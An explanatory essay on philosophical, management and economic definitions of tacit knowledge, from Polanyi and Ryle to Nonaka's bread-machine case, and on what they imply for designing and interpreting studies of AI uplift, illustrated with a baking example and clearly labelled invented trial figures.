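# Definitions of tacit knowledge and what they imply for AI uplift in technical work

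## What tacit knowledge and AI uplift mean

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, into words. Examples are a baker's feel for when dough is ready and a mechanic's ability to hear that an engine is running badly. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who brought the term into use in the 1950s, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Scholars in several fields have since adopted the term but disagree about what it covers, above all about whether anyone could write it down.

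The disagreement matters in practice now that AI systems can answer in language. Some analysts hold that unwritten skill keeps dangerous or difficult technical work out of reach of novices, however much they read. Others expect AI to supply that skill in words. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, see merit in both views. They call skill, rather than knowledge, the usual barrier for an untrained person in biology, and they suggest that AI could help pass on tacit knowledge.

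### A recipe for bread

Suppose a baker writes her recipe for a white loaf on a card. It lists 500 grams of strong flour, 350 of water, 10 of salt and 7 of dried yeast. The steps are to mix these, knead the dough for ten minutes until smooth, leave it to double in size, shape it, leave it for another hour and bake it at 230 °C for 35 minutes. All of this is explicit knowledge, meaning knowledge stated in words, numbers, diagrams or code that another person can use.

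She left out three things that she could have added in one line each. She thought it was too obvious to mention that the water should be lukewarm. She didn't say that most readers should set their ovens a little higher than she does, because she has never baked in another oven and hasn't noticed that hers runs hot. She also kept back the name of the mill that supplies her flour, because a competitor might see the card.

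The instruction to knead until smooth is different. As she kneads, the dough drags, then tears, then begins to stretch, and she adjusts her pressure to match without deciding to. If a pupil asks what she is feeling for, she may answer that finished dough feels like an earlobe. The comparison helps someone who has handled dough before but does little for anyone else.

The people who eat bread decide among themselves what counts as a good loaf. Customers in one town want a dark crust that customers in the next would send back as burnt. Tuscan bakers traditionally leave out the salt, which our baker has never considered doing. She learned her standard by living among people who share it and watching what they buy, and if their taste changes, hers probably will too.

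Her know-how is her ability to do all this well, as distinct from knowing facts about it. Management writers often treat know-how and tacit knowledge as the same thing. Hadjimichael and Tsoukas searched for the two terms as synonyms in their review of that literature, *Towards a Better Understanding of Tacit Knowledge in Organizations*. The baking example gives a reason to keep them apart, since some of the baker's know-how is already written on the card and the detail about lukewarm water could be added.

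Articulating know-how also differs from codifying it. To articulate it is to put it into words for someone on one occasion, as when a baker watches her nephew knead and tells him to stop when the dough springs back. To codify it is to record it in a lasting form that people who never meet her can use. Codifying is harder because she cannot see the reader's dough and has to guess which words the reader will understand. If she writes "70 per cent hydration", another baker knows that the water weighs 70 per cent as much as the flour, but her nephew does not understand. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, draws on work by economists to argue that what is codified for one person may be tacit for another and incomprehensible to a third. Sorting knowledge into written and unwritten therefore requires asking who will read it.

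Scholars disagree even about what a finished recipe card conveys. Hadjimichael and Tsoukas use their own example of a bread recipe to group the scholars they review. Some regard the recipe as the baker's tacit knowledge made explicit, so that a reader can simply bake from it. Others think it is useless until readers combine it with skills they already have, starting with the ability to read a recipe and make the movements. Hadjimichael and Tsoukas also describe a third view, that the baker has restated part of what she knows for a new setting and that what she does always involves more than she tells.

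### Not yet said, costly to say, impossible to say

A person who calls the baker's knowledge tacit may be claiming that nobody has yet stated it, that stating it would take a lot of effort, or that nobody could state it at all. Writers do not always keep these claims separate. Gourlay, in *'Tacit knowledge'*, looked at how researchers apply the term and found that some define tacit knowledge as inexpressible, while others call it difficult to express or merely note that people seldom express it. Kimble reports that the usual description in the knowledge-management literature covers both knowledge that nobody can describe and knowledge that people can describe with some difficulty.

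Knowledge is "not yet said" if nobody has put it into words so far. This is true of the lukewarm water only until someone asks the baker about it. You can test the claim by asking, or by looking for another baker who has already written it down.

"Costly to say" is a claim about effort. To explain how her dough should feel on a cold morning, the baker might need a thermometer, a camera, a patient interviewer and a few dozen batches. The blog Commoncog notes that researchers who study how experienced people make decisions at work often take weeks or months to draw out that expertise. The person who knows may also lose by telling, as the baker would if she named her mill. Knowledge that was costly to say in 1990 may no longer be, now that anyone with a phone can film how they knead.

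"Impossible to say" is a claim about every possible attempt, so it needs an argument, not just a record of failed attempts. It can mean that no description of the baker's kneading could be complete, or that no description, however complete, would enable a reader to knead. Even if a food scientist measured the force of her hands at every instant and published the figures, a novice who had them would still make a mess of the dough. The second meaning is the one that matters for what an AI system can do for that novice.

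Observation alone rarely settles which of these claims is true. Gourlay collects several cases, including one of a lime-kiln operator who broke off an interview because his kiln did not sound right. When pressed afterwards, he could not, or would not, describe the sound. Perhaps nobody had ever asked him to, and a few weeks with a recorder might or might not have produced a description. The published account does not record whether anything was wrong with the kiln, so it is not certain that he knew anything.

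Another of Gourlay's examples concerns experienced typists, who cannot put the keys back in their places on a keyboard although they once consciously learned where every key is. Yet the layout is thoroughly codified, since any picture of a keyboard shows it. Knowledge that one person cannot put into words may already be written down. According to Kimble, *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) criticizes other writers for a related mistake, calling all uncodified knowledge "tacit". It distinguishes knowledge that people have articulated, knowledge that they could articulate but have not, and knowledge that nobody can articulate.

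The opposite mistake is to conclude that somebody must have put the knowledge into words because a product works. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi claimed in 1995 that the makers of a home bread machine had made a master baker's tacit knowledge explicit and built it into the machine and its manual. Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested this claim in *The bread-making machine* by making bread with and without a machine and comparing the actions involved. They concluded that the machine reproduces the mechanical side of only a few of the baker's actions, and that it succeeds because the people around it supply much of the rest. On their account, the baker's knowledge never passed into the machine, and people had instead rearranged the work so that a much simpler set of movements was enough. This is an interpretation, and a defender of Nonaka and Takeuchi could reply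 that people only wanted an edible loaf. Even so, it means that a good result from a novice using a machine or an AI system is weak evidence that anyone has articulated what the expert knows.

### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is how much more people achieve with an AI system than similar people achieve with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. Researchers measure it by giving the system to some people and not others, preferably at random, and comparing the results. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners of such studies, calls the term "uplift" a misnomer because some studies find no improvement. Measured uplift can also be negative if the system misleads people or wastes their time.

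Not all institutions use "uplift" in this sense. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, that the UK's AI Safety Institute meant help to people with harmful aims, and that OpenAI, which rarely used the word, meant the change in performance from one version of a model to the next. Two reports of "uplift" may therefore be about different things. Readers can interpret a figure only if its author names the user, the task, the baseline and the outcome, as well as the AI system itself, which its developer can change during a study without telling anyone.

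Uplift depends partly on who the user is. Professional bakers can make a decent white loaf without an AI assistant, so a trial on them would find no uplift. Among beginners, it matters whether they are new to the task, to AI, or to both. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

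The task a study tests limits what its result can support. A study of white loaves, for example, is weak evidence about croissants. Another practitioner warned that finding no uplift on one route to a goal does not rule out uplift on the routes the study left out.

Baselines are harder to define than they seem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, describes a common design in which one group has AI tools and the other has basic internet access. It adds that researchers can set up the comparison group in many ways, and that its members may use commercial AI tools at home after hours. If the comparison group also gets a good baking book, the measured uplift from the same assistant will probably shrink. Programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out,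 so even the meaning of "without AI" depends on which tools people had at the time.

Tacit knowledge matters when choosing which outcome to measure. Imagine a trial with 200 people who have never baked. All of them have the internet, and half also have an AI assistant. Each person first writes a plan for a white loaf, which a professional baker marks as adequate or not. They then bake one, and a panel accepts or rejects it without knowing who made it. The numbers below are invented.

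| Outcome (invented numbers) | Internet only, 100 people | Internet and assistant, 100 people | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate written plan | 30 | 75 | 45 | 2.5 |
| Acceptable loaf | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1.0 |

The risk ratio is the success rate in the group with the assistant divided by the success rate in the group without it, so 1 means no difference. The ratio is 2.5 for the plan and 1 for the loaf. Both figures are correct, and a newspaper could report either as "the uplift".

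The fact that baking takes skill is not enough to explain the second row. Suppose that 20 people in each group have the manual skill to make good dough, and that an acceptable loaf requires both that skill and an adequate plan. If all 20 would have found an adequate plan on the internet anyway, the table comes out as shown, because the assistant's extra plans go only to people who cannot carry them out. But if skill and planning are independent, 30 per cent of the 20 have an adequate plan with the internet alone, which gives 6 acceptable loaves, and 75 per cent have one with the assistant, which gives 15. The risk ratio for loaves is then 2.5, the same as for plans, even though the assistant has not improved anyone's manual skill. So it does not follow from "novices lack the skill" that "AI will not help them" unless hardly any novices have the skill, or those who do would have had an adequate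 plan without AI.

Romero-Severson and colleagues draw the same distinction with the term "real uplift", meaning a gain in what an unskilled person can do in a laboratory, as opposed to a gain in knowledge. Their pilot also shows how much the measured gap between groups can depend on the choice of outcome. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a standard biology task. Five had the internet, and five had the internet and o1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Three of the five with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it, a gap of 40 percentage points. With a second attempt allowed, the counts were four and three, a gap of 20 points. Ten people are too few to distinguish either gap from chance, and an expert briefly helped participants who got stuck, so Romero-Severson and colleagues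 claim only that the results are consistent with uplift.

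## How Polanyi, Ryle and later philosophers define it

According to Hadjimichael and Tsoukas, management scholars who discuss tacit knowledge mostly cite the philosophers Michael Polanyi and Gilbert Ryle. Both argued in the mid-twentieth century that people can use a statement only because they already have some skill. They gave different arguments for this, and their accounts differ on how much of a skill anyone could state.

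### Attending from the parts to the whole

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, took seeing as his model. When you wave your hand in front of your face, the light reaching your eyes keeps changing, yet you see one hand of constant size, shape and colour. Polanyi thought that you do this by relying on a great many clues, from the edge of your vision, your eye muscles and your inner ear. He supports this with a small experiment. If you look at your finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and move the finger back and forth, it seems to swell as it comes closer. The paper hides the surroundings you would normally see from the corner of your eye, and without them the finger no longer looks constant, even though you were not attending to them before.

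Polanyi calls your awareness of the finger focal and your awareness of the clues subsidiary. A clue is subsidiary because you rely on it to attend to something else, whether or not you are conscious of it. You can't feel your eye muscles contract, but you could look straight at the surroundings whenever you liked. Polanyi says that we attend from the clues to the object, and he calls the act of combining the clues "tacit knowing".

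You recognise a friend in a crowd by relying on her eyes, her jaw and how they fit together, but you usually can't say how you did it. Someone feeling his way in the dark with a stick at first notices only the jerks against his palm. With practice he feels the tip touching things. The jerks still reach his hand, but he now attends from them to whatever the stick has hit.

If you turn your attention back to the parts, you lose the whole. If you repeat a word aloud several times while attending to your tongue and lips, it becomes mere noise. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can bring his playing to a halt. Polanyi argues that this happens because nobody can look at a thing and through it at the same time. But he allows that the loss is rarely complete, and that alternating between the parts and the whole can improve understanding of both. His account therefore leaves room for a coach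 who makes the pianist drill one awkward fingering before he plays the piece again.

Skills have the same structure. A cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or the wrong idea, and still ride well. He is aware of his small corrections only as part of riding, and Polanyi thinks this awareness may not be enough for him to identify them.

Polanyi also cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them when asked. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding for some years and then accepted it. Polanyi says he would not rely on it so much if he had not already had better-documented evidence. The experiment shows only that the subjects could not say which syllables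 came before a shock, not that nobody could, because the experimenters could have listed them.

### What "we can know more than we can tell" leaves out

Polanyi's best-known sentence, "we can know more than we can tell", comes at the start of his book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Gerard, in *The Tacit Knowing Framework*, argues that Polanyi meant it to interest readers in a more complex theory, not to serve as a definition by itself. The philosopher Tim Thornton points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013) that the sentence alone does not settle whether the knowledge has not yet been put into words or cannot be. He also asks whether each part is impossible to put into words or only all the parts at once.

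Polanyi considers a case in the book where people find a way to tell what they know. Police artists had begun to help witnesses describe a face by letting them choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. He replies that the witness knew more than she could tell before the police gave her the pictures, and that she still cannot say how she matches a picture to her memory. The first reply concerns only what she could tell at the time. The second shifts the claim from the face to the matching, which someone might one day find a way to describe too.

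Polanyi's account of the structure of tacit knowledge is therefore a better source for his definition than his slogan, "we can know more than we can tell." On this account, knowledge is tacit when a person relies on it while attending to something else. As a result, she often cannot say what she is relying on, but Polanyi also includes cases in which she could identify every part. For example, a reader can spell each word on this page but relies on the words while attending to their meaning.

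Gerard stresses that Polanyi meant tacit knowing to cover intellectual as well as practical knowing. Medical students, for example, struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and scientists, in Polanyi's view, rely on clues they cannot list when they sense that a problem is worth pursuing. Polanyi also treats tacit knowing more as an act than as a stock of hidden facts.

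Polanyi's vocabulary has made his meaning harder for readers to see. According to the Polish study *Kłopoty z wiedzą niejawną (tacit knowledge)*, the phrase "tacit knowledge" occurs only twice in *Personal Knowledge*, his major work of 1958, and its meaning differs, referring once to a person's unspoken grasp of what a text says and once to a scientist's grasp of what science is. The study also lists the many pairs of terms he used for related contrasts, including subsidiary and focal, unspecifiable and specifiable, and personal and impersonal. Later writers who adopted one pair did not necessarily adopt the others.

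### Why Polanyi thinks explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowing

Polanyi holds that explicit knowledge is of no use until someone understands and applies it, and that both are acts of tacit knowing. To understand a sentence, you attend from its sounds or marks to what it is about. To apply it, you have to recognize that the thing in front of you is what it refers to. More sentences can help with either task, but you have to understand and apply those too. He concludes that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, and that wholly explicit knowledge is "unthinkable". Ray (2009), in *Rethinking Polanyi's Concept of Tacit Knowledge*, quotes a stronger statement by Polanyi, that words, formulae, maps and graphs are strictly meaningless without this tacit contribution.

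His best example is a formula for riding a bicycle. A cyclist who tips to one side should steer into a curve on that side, and the radius of the curve, r, should be proportional to the square of his speed, v, divided by the angle of imbalance, a:

r ∝ v² / a

The missing constant comes from elementary mechanics. For a small angle of tilt a, measured in radians, a cyclist moving at speed v needs a curve of radius r, which is roughly v² / (g × a), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second (18 kilometres an hour) and a tilt of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Doubling the tilt to 10 degrees halves the radius, while doubling the speed at 5 degrees quadruples it to about 117 metres. Polanyi accepts that the rule for balancing can be stated, since he states it himself, but he claims that the statement is "ineffectual, unless known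 tacitly", and reading the formula will not keep a beginner upright.

The sociologist Harry Collins has remarked that a robot with much faster reactions might ride by this formula, so this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton objects that what a robot does cannot change how a human cyclist knows what he knows. He makes the same point about typing. A practised typist, a beginner hunting for the keys and a machine may all produce the same page, but on one plausible analysis the typist has tacit knowledge of the keyboard, the beginner has explicit knowledge and the machine has none. Collins is asking whether anyone can spell out the task, while Thornton is asking how a particular person grasps it.

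Polanyi did not think instruction was worthless. Suppose that someone who has never seen a car learns a driving manual by heart. He uses the illustrations to identify the parts, then sits at the wheel and tries to do as the text prescribes. As he practises, the text moves to the back of his mind and skill almost entirely takes its place. (Polanyi's own driving was apparently no advertisement for this. Ray reports that the economist John Jewkes once chose to walk in the rain rather than get into a car with him.)

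Polanyi argues that a teacher who passes on a skill has not told the pupil what she knows, because the pupil must discover by his own effort something that she could not tell him and that he cannot tell afterwards either. This is plausible for balancing on a bicycle. But the pupil's share of the work may be large or small, and the argument gives no way to measure it. Much of a baker's recipe requires only reading and pouring, which nearly every adult can do. So even if explicit knowledge always depends on something tacit, written instructions could be enough for many tasks and hopeless for others.

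### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and argued that knowing how does not consist in knowing any number of facts. He was opposing the view, which he traced perhaps to Plato, that an action is intelligent only because the person considers some truth or rule and then acts on it.

Ryle asks us to imagine a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick she can think of. The opponent memorises them all, yet he may still play stupidly. He might not think of the right maxim when he needs it, might not see that it fits the position, or might not know how to apply it. Ryle thinks nobody could have made the opponent a good player just by telling him truths.

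The same gap can appear in what looks like purely factual knowledge. Ryle imagines a person who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley as part of a memorised list. When told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, he cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle would say that he no longer knows the distance from Oxford to Henley, or at least that he has it only as a museum has exhibits, not as a workshop has tools. On this view, knowing a fact involves knowing how to use it.

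His main argument is a regress, an explanation that always needs another explanation of the same kind. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Suppose that a person acts intelligently only if she first considers a rule for acting, and considers it intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. So before she can consider the rule intelligently, she must intelligently consider another rule, about how to consider rules.
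4. That requires her to consider a further rule, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of preliminaries, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.
6. People do act intelligently. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false.

Ryle argues that intelligent acts cannot all borrow their intelligence from earlier ones, just as nobody could get a loan in a world where nobody had any money. At least one act must be intelligent without having borrowed from another.

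Ryle has another regress argument, about applying rules rather than considering them, which he takes from Lewis Carroll. (The bread example is new here.) Suppose a pupil accepts that the dough is ready to shape if it has doubled in size, and that it has doubled, but doesn't see that it is ready. His teacher adds that if both of those statements are true, then the dough is ready. He accepts this too but still draws no conclusion, and she could go on adding such statements forever. The pupil lacks the ability to infer one truth from others, and accepting another truth will not give him that ability.

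Some of Ryle's opponents said that a skilled person knows the rules "implicitly" even if she has never formulated them. Ryle rejects this as an evasion. He argues that a fool could have all this implicit knowledge and still not know how to use it, so it doesn't explain skill. Know-how in Ryle's sense counts as tacit knowledge if that term means skill that does not consist in statements, but not if it means unspoken statements stored in the mind.

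Ryle is also more hopeful than Polanyi about how much of a skill people can put into words. He says a skilled performance follows some method, so it is always possible in principle to explain why the person tends to succeed. Mrs Beeton could write down good cooks' methods because they were already using them. Ryle calls recipes and maxims "banisters for toddlers", useful only to people who are still learning. But a cook cannot acquire the skill by collecting them, because she needs exercises, examples and someone to correct her.

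The best performer doesn't necessarily give the best advice. Advising well requires the ability to abstract, to express and to impress, as Ryle puts it, and someone may have these abilities without being able to do the thing. Ryle therefore takes a fairly favourable view of manuals, even though he claims that experts "can only show what they know" by working skilfully. Experts, or others on their behalf, can state the principles of their craft, but stating them doesn't pass on the mastery.

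### The intellectualist reply

Intellectualism is the view that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. It was out of favour for decades after Ryle, until Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived it in *Knowing How* (2001). They began with grammar. Knowing where to buy flour means knowing, of some place, that you can buy it there, and knowing whom to ask means knowing, of some person, that she is the one to ask. They saw no reason to treat "knows how to" differently. On their account, as Bzdak (2008) simplifies it, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows of some way that it is a way for her to ride one, and knows this "under a practical mode of presentation".

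Ryle's regress argument assumes that a person must consider a piece of knowledge before using it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* calls the contemplation premise. Stanley and Williamson reply that this is false if considering is a deliberate act, and they borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet. As you leave a room, you turn the knob and push the door, using your knowledge that doors open this way without stopping to think about it. If people can use what they know without first considering it, an intellectualist doesn't have to accept the premise, and the regress never starts.

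Whether this reply refutes Ryle depends on what his argument was, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct it. The reply works well against the regress about considering rules, but less well against the regress about applying them. The memorising chess player knew the truths but could not use them, and the fact that good players use theirs without reflection does not explain what he lacked.

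Stanley and Williamson meet this difficulty with the practical mode of presentation. A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something, and philosophers introduced the idea for reasons unrelated to skill. Suppose that John looks into a mirror, takes it for a window and sees a man whose trousers are on fire. He believes that the man's trousers are on fire, but he looks for water only when he realises that he is the man. On a common view of belief, he believed the same proposition all along but came to think of the man as himself. Stanley and Williamson hold that Hannah differs in a similar way from a friend who has never ridden but watches a cyclist and correctly believes "that is a way for me to ride". Both may know the same proposition, but only Hannah thinks of that way of riding under a practical mode of presentation.

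The phrase may bring back the tacit element that intellectualism seemed to remove. One test is what it would take to move each person from one way of thinking to the other. John will reach for the water once somebody tells him "that's you", but nobody can produce the same change in Hannah's friend by telling her something. She needs a bicycle and some practice. Stanley and Williamson themselves accept that thinking of a way practically involves complex dispositions, or tendencies to act and respond in particular ways as the situation changes, and a friend who had these would almost be able to ride.

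An intellectualist can answer that Hannah still knows no fact that she cannot state. She can say "this is a way to ride" while riding, and the rest is a matter of how she knows it. This answer contradicts the view that skill consists of facts too subtle for language, but it hardly conflicts with Polanyi, who said that people can state the principles of cycling yet can't use them until they have taken them in tacitly. The intellectualist assigns the part that words do not convey to how people know rather than what they know, but it is just as hard for a learner to acquire.

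Stanley and Williamson introduced the phrase "practical mode of presentation" to solve what Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, calls the sufficiency problem. A person could apparently know that something is a way to swim without knowing how to swim, so an intellectualist has to explain why swimmers' knowledge is enough when other people's is not. Glick concludes that appealing to practical modes of presentation cannot adequately explain this. If the phrase only means "in whatever way a person who knows how to swim thinks of it", it labels the difference without explaining it.

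Stanley and Williamson say that a ski instructor may know how to perform a complicated stunt that he cannot perform himself, which fits their view that know-how is knowledge rather than ability. But if the instructor lacks the dispositions that go with a practical way of thinking, it is unclear how he meets their condition for knowing how. If he has enough of these dispositions to meet it, they need to say which ones he can lack. It may be simpler to say that he knows how people do the stunt, which is what he needs to teach it, and that "knows how" can refer to more than one thing.

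Williams (2008), in *Propositional knowledge and know-how*, concludes that know-how sometimes consists in knowing facts, but not always. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes Stanley and Williamson's proposal as highly contested and reports that philosophers have since offered alternatives on both sides. He thinks an account of know-how must do justice to both skill and rationality, and that these demands are hard to reconcile.

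### Saying "like this"

Thornton and Neil Gascoigne take a middle position in their book *Tacit Knowledge* (2013). In an article from the same year, Thornton describes the problem this position has to solve. The more a philosopher does to show that tacit knowledge is tacit, the harder it becomes to show that it is knowledge, and vice versa. If nobody can say anything about what a person knows, it is hard to see why we should call it knowledge and not just something that happens, but if we can say exactly what the person knows, it no longer seems tacit.

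The baker's oven runs hot without her having noticed, and her loaves come out well at 230 °C on the dial partly because of the extra heat. It would be strange to say that she tacitly knows about the extra heat, since she is not responding to the temperature and would set the same number on an accurate oven. Her kneading is different, because she responds to the dough and can tell when she has got it wrong. Thornton makes a similar objection to a case in which scientists copied a working design without knowing which feature mattered. He doubts that they had any knowledge of that feature, tacit or otherwise, because they did not succeed by being sensitive to it.

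Gascoigne and Thornton's solution is that people can articulate practical knowledge, but only in context, using demonstratives, which are words such as "this" and "that" whose reference depends on where and when someone says them. The baker presses the dough with the heel of her hand and tells her nephew, "Push it like this." She has told him something that could be false, for instance if her hand slipped. But readers would learn nothing from the same sentence printed on the recipe card. In the terms used earlier, her know-how is knowledge because she can articulate it, but it is tacit because she cannot codify it in words that work without the context.

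Someone who sides with Polanyi will suspect that the nephew learns from the push and that the words only draw his attention to it. He has to work out whether "this" refers to the angle of her wrist, the force, the rhythm or the moment she stops, and pointing doesn't settle which. She can narrow it down by adding "not the wrist, the weight behind it", or by putting his hand under hers. He still has to grasp something for himself, and Polanyi thought this was the part a teacher can't tell. Gascoigne and Thornton can accept this and reply that any sentence requires a hearer who can understand it. "Add 10 grams of salt" is articulate even though a two-year-old can't understand it.

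That reply makes the dispute partly about the word "articulate". If articulating a skill means expressing it to someone equipped to follow, "like this" qualifies. If it means giving the hearer the skill, very few sentences qualify, and many ordinary written instructions do not. A customer who has never kneaded can also point to the baker's hands and correctly say "she does it like this". His "like this" picks out the same movement as hers, so the words alone cannot show that she knows how to knead. She differs from him in what she can go on to do, much as Hannah differed from her friend.

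The requirement that the act be present is also somewhat vague. A film lets someone say "like this" to people who will never meet the baker, and it may show the position of her hands almost as well as standing beside her would, but it won't let them feel the dough. How well a recording, a photograph or a conversation about one can replace the act depends on which feature "this" refers to and whether the learner has access to it.

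| View | What people can put into words | To whom | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polanyi | Rules, formulas and some of the particulars, but not the act of combining them | Learners who can already understand and apply the words | Learners must work out for themselves, in practice, what the teacher could not tell them |
| Ryle | In principle, the method behind any skilled performance | Chiefly novices and the half-trained | Someone must be good at giving advice, and the learner needs exercises and correction |
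| Stanley and Williamson | That a certain way is a way to do the thing | Anyone who can identify the way, for example by watching it | Hearers gain the fact from words, but know how only if they also think of the way practically |
| Gascoigne and Thornton | Practical knowledge, with demonstratives such as "like this" | Someone present who can see or feel what "this" refers to | The speaker performs or points to the act while speaking |

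## How management scholars and economists define it

Management scholars took up the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1990s largely because companies lose know-how when experienced staff leave and risk revealing it to competitors when they write it down. Economists asked when knowledge is worth writing down. Writers in both fields cite Polanyi, but many use the term in a sense he would have rejected.

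### Three views in the management literature

Hadjimichael and Tsoukas found 251 articles on tacit knowledge in 17 leading management journals. They dropped 80 in which the idea played only a minor part and sorted the other 171 by how each author thought tacit knowledge relates to explicit knowledge.

| View | How tacit and explicit knowledge relate | Leading advocates | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
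| Conversion | People can turn either kind into the other, and either may be enough for a task | Nonaka | 113 (66%) |
| Interactional | They are separate kinds, and people must join them in order to act | Cook and Brown | 39 (23%) |
| Practice | Nobody can separate them, and people can put only part of what they know into words | Tsoukas | 19 (11%) |

Many authors never stated a view, so Hadjimichael and Tsoukas had to use some judgement in sorting them. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, for instance, did not say whether people can turn tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Hadjimichael and Tsoukas put him in the conversion group because he proposed a way to measure tacit knowledge, and they reasoned that anything a test can capture is potentially convertible. That is debatable, because you can measure how well someone rides a bicycle without putting any of the riding into words. Tsoukas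 is also the main advocate of the practice view.

A large majority of the articles, 113, say that people can convert tacit knowledge, but only 10 of them set out or test that claim. The other 103 mostly assume it while studying something else, such as how well teams perform or which foreign markets companies enter.

### Nonaka's four conversions

Ikujiro Nonaka did more than anyone to bring the term into management. He describes tacit knowledge as subjective, tied to action and largely unconscious, and explicit knowledge as objective and open to inspection. He places them at opposite ends of a continuum, and he thinks companies create new knowledge by moving it back and forth between the two forms. In 1995 he and Hirotaka Takeuchi illustrated this with a bread-making machine from Matsushita (now Panasonic).

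Matsushita brought out Japan's first fully automatic home bread-maker in 1987. Its developers had trouble with the temperature and with different flours and yeasts, but their main problem was not knowing how to make a machine knead. The company sent Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, to learn from a master baker. Nonaka and Takeuchi identify four knowledge conversions in what followed.

1. Socialisation passes tacit knowledge from one person to another through shared activity. Tanaka spent time learning to knead and noticed that the baker twisted the dough as well as stretching it.
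2. Externalisation turns tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, often with the help of a metaphor. Tanaka described the movement to Matsushita's engineers as a "twisting stretch".
3. Combination puts pieces of explicit knowledge together. The engineers combined her phrase with what they knew of engineering and, after a year of trial and error, had a specification for the product and a manual.
4. Internalisation turns explicit knowledge back into tacit knowledge. The team came to take the new understanding of kneading for granted, and another cycle could begin.

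Nonaka's case depends mostly on the second step, because people plainly learn from one another by working together and engineers plainly combine specifications. But the engineers didn't understand "twisting stretch" when Tanaka first said it. According to Nonaka and Takeuchi's account, they had to spend time with the baker and feel the dough themselves. So they didn't get her knowledge from the phrase. It may still have saved them a lot of time, since someone who knows that the twist matters can look for it among everything else a baker's hands do. In this way the phrase is less like a set of instructions than like Gascoigne and Thornton's "like this", which helps a person who can see or feel what the speaker means.

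Ray objects to the way Nonaka defines his terms. Nonaka describes converting tacit knowledge as "finding a way to express the inexpressible", which is impossible, because anything a person expresses was expressible. If he only meant that people sometimes find words for what they had not yet expressed, he was right, but few would disagree. Nonaka and Takeuchi also describe explicit knowledge as words or numbers that anyone can understand. Ray replies that nobody could learn such a perfect language, or use it to say anything new, without risking misunderstanding.

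Tsoukas has called this reading of Polanyi the "Great Misunderstanding" in management studies. The charge is fair as a criticism of how Polanyi was read, since he thought wholly explicit knowledge was unthinkable. But Nonaka could have misread Polanyi and still be right about companies, so the evidence for his claims about them has to be judged separately.

That evidence covers two different kinds of tacit knowledge. Gourlay points out that Nonaka distinguishes technical know-how, such as kneading, from mental models, the assumptions people make about the world. Nonaka illustrates the sharing of know-how with the bread-maker and the sharing of mental models with reports of brainstorming. A colleague's question may be enough to get a manager to state her long-held assumption that customers want cheap bread, but no amount of questioning will teach the colleague to knead. So a successful brainstorming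 session is poor evidence that people can convert manual skill.

Hadjimichael and Tsoukas cite a 2005 study by Dyck and colleagues that found all of Nonaka's four conversions in a small manufacturing firm. This gives Nonaka some support, but people in almost any workplace talk, write things down, read them and practise. Seeing them do so doesn't establish that the same knowledge passed from one form to the next.

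One result from the conversion literature fits poorly with Nonaka's account. Singh and Agrawal (2011) studied companies that hired people for their earlier inventions and found that the inventors stayed as closely involved in using their own ideas as before. Researchers had expected the inventors' tacit knowledge to spread through the company, so that colleagues would gradually need them less. The usual explanation is that such knowledge reaches only the people who work directly with its holder. The inventors might also have preferred to keep the work, or their colleagues might have had no reason to learn it.

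### What the bread-making machine took over

Collins and Ribeiro compared baking with and without the machine using a theory Collins had developed with the philosopher Martin Kusch, which divides intentional actions into two types. In mimeomorphic actions, people try to repeat the same movements each time, much as a machine would. The software-testing blog DevelopSense gives their example of a golf swing. In polimorphic actions, the right movements depend on the social situation. When you greet someone, you might shake hands, wave or nod, and doing exactly the same thing every time would soon stop being a greeting.

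A machine can copy a mimeomorphic action without understanding anything, because only the movements matter. Collins and Ribeiro concluded that the bread-maker copies the mechanical side of a few such actions. Pushing and turning the dough is probably one of them. For other parts of the work, the machine or the people using it do something different that serves the same purpose. For example, a baker presses the dough to check whether it has been kneaded enough, but a machine can run for a fixed time instead.

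A fixed time works only if the dough is nearly the same for every loaf, which people have to ensure. The designers must choose a recipe that suits the machine, and the millers and yeast companies must sell ingredients that behave the same way from packet to packet. The owner must read the manual, buy the right flour, weigh it and notice if the paddle has fallen out. She must also decide whether the bread is any good, a polimorphic judgement like those the baker's customers make. A master baker working by hand needs none of this help from designers and owners.

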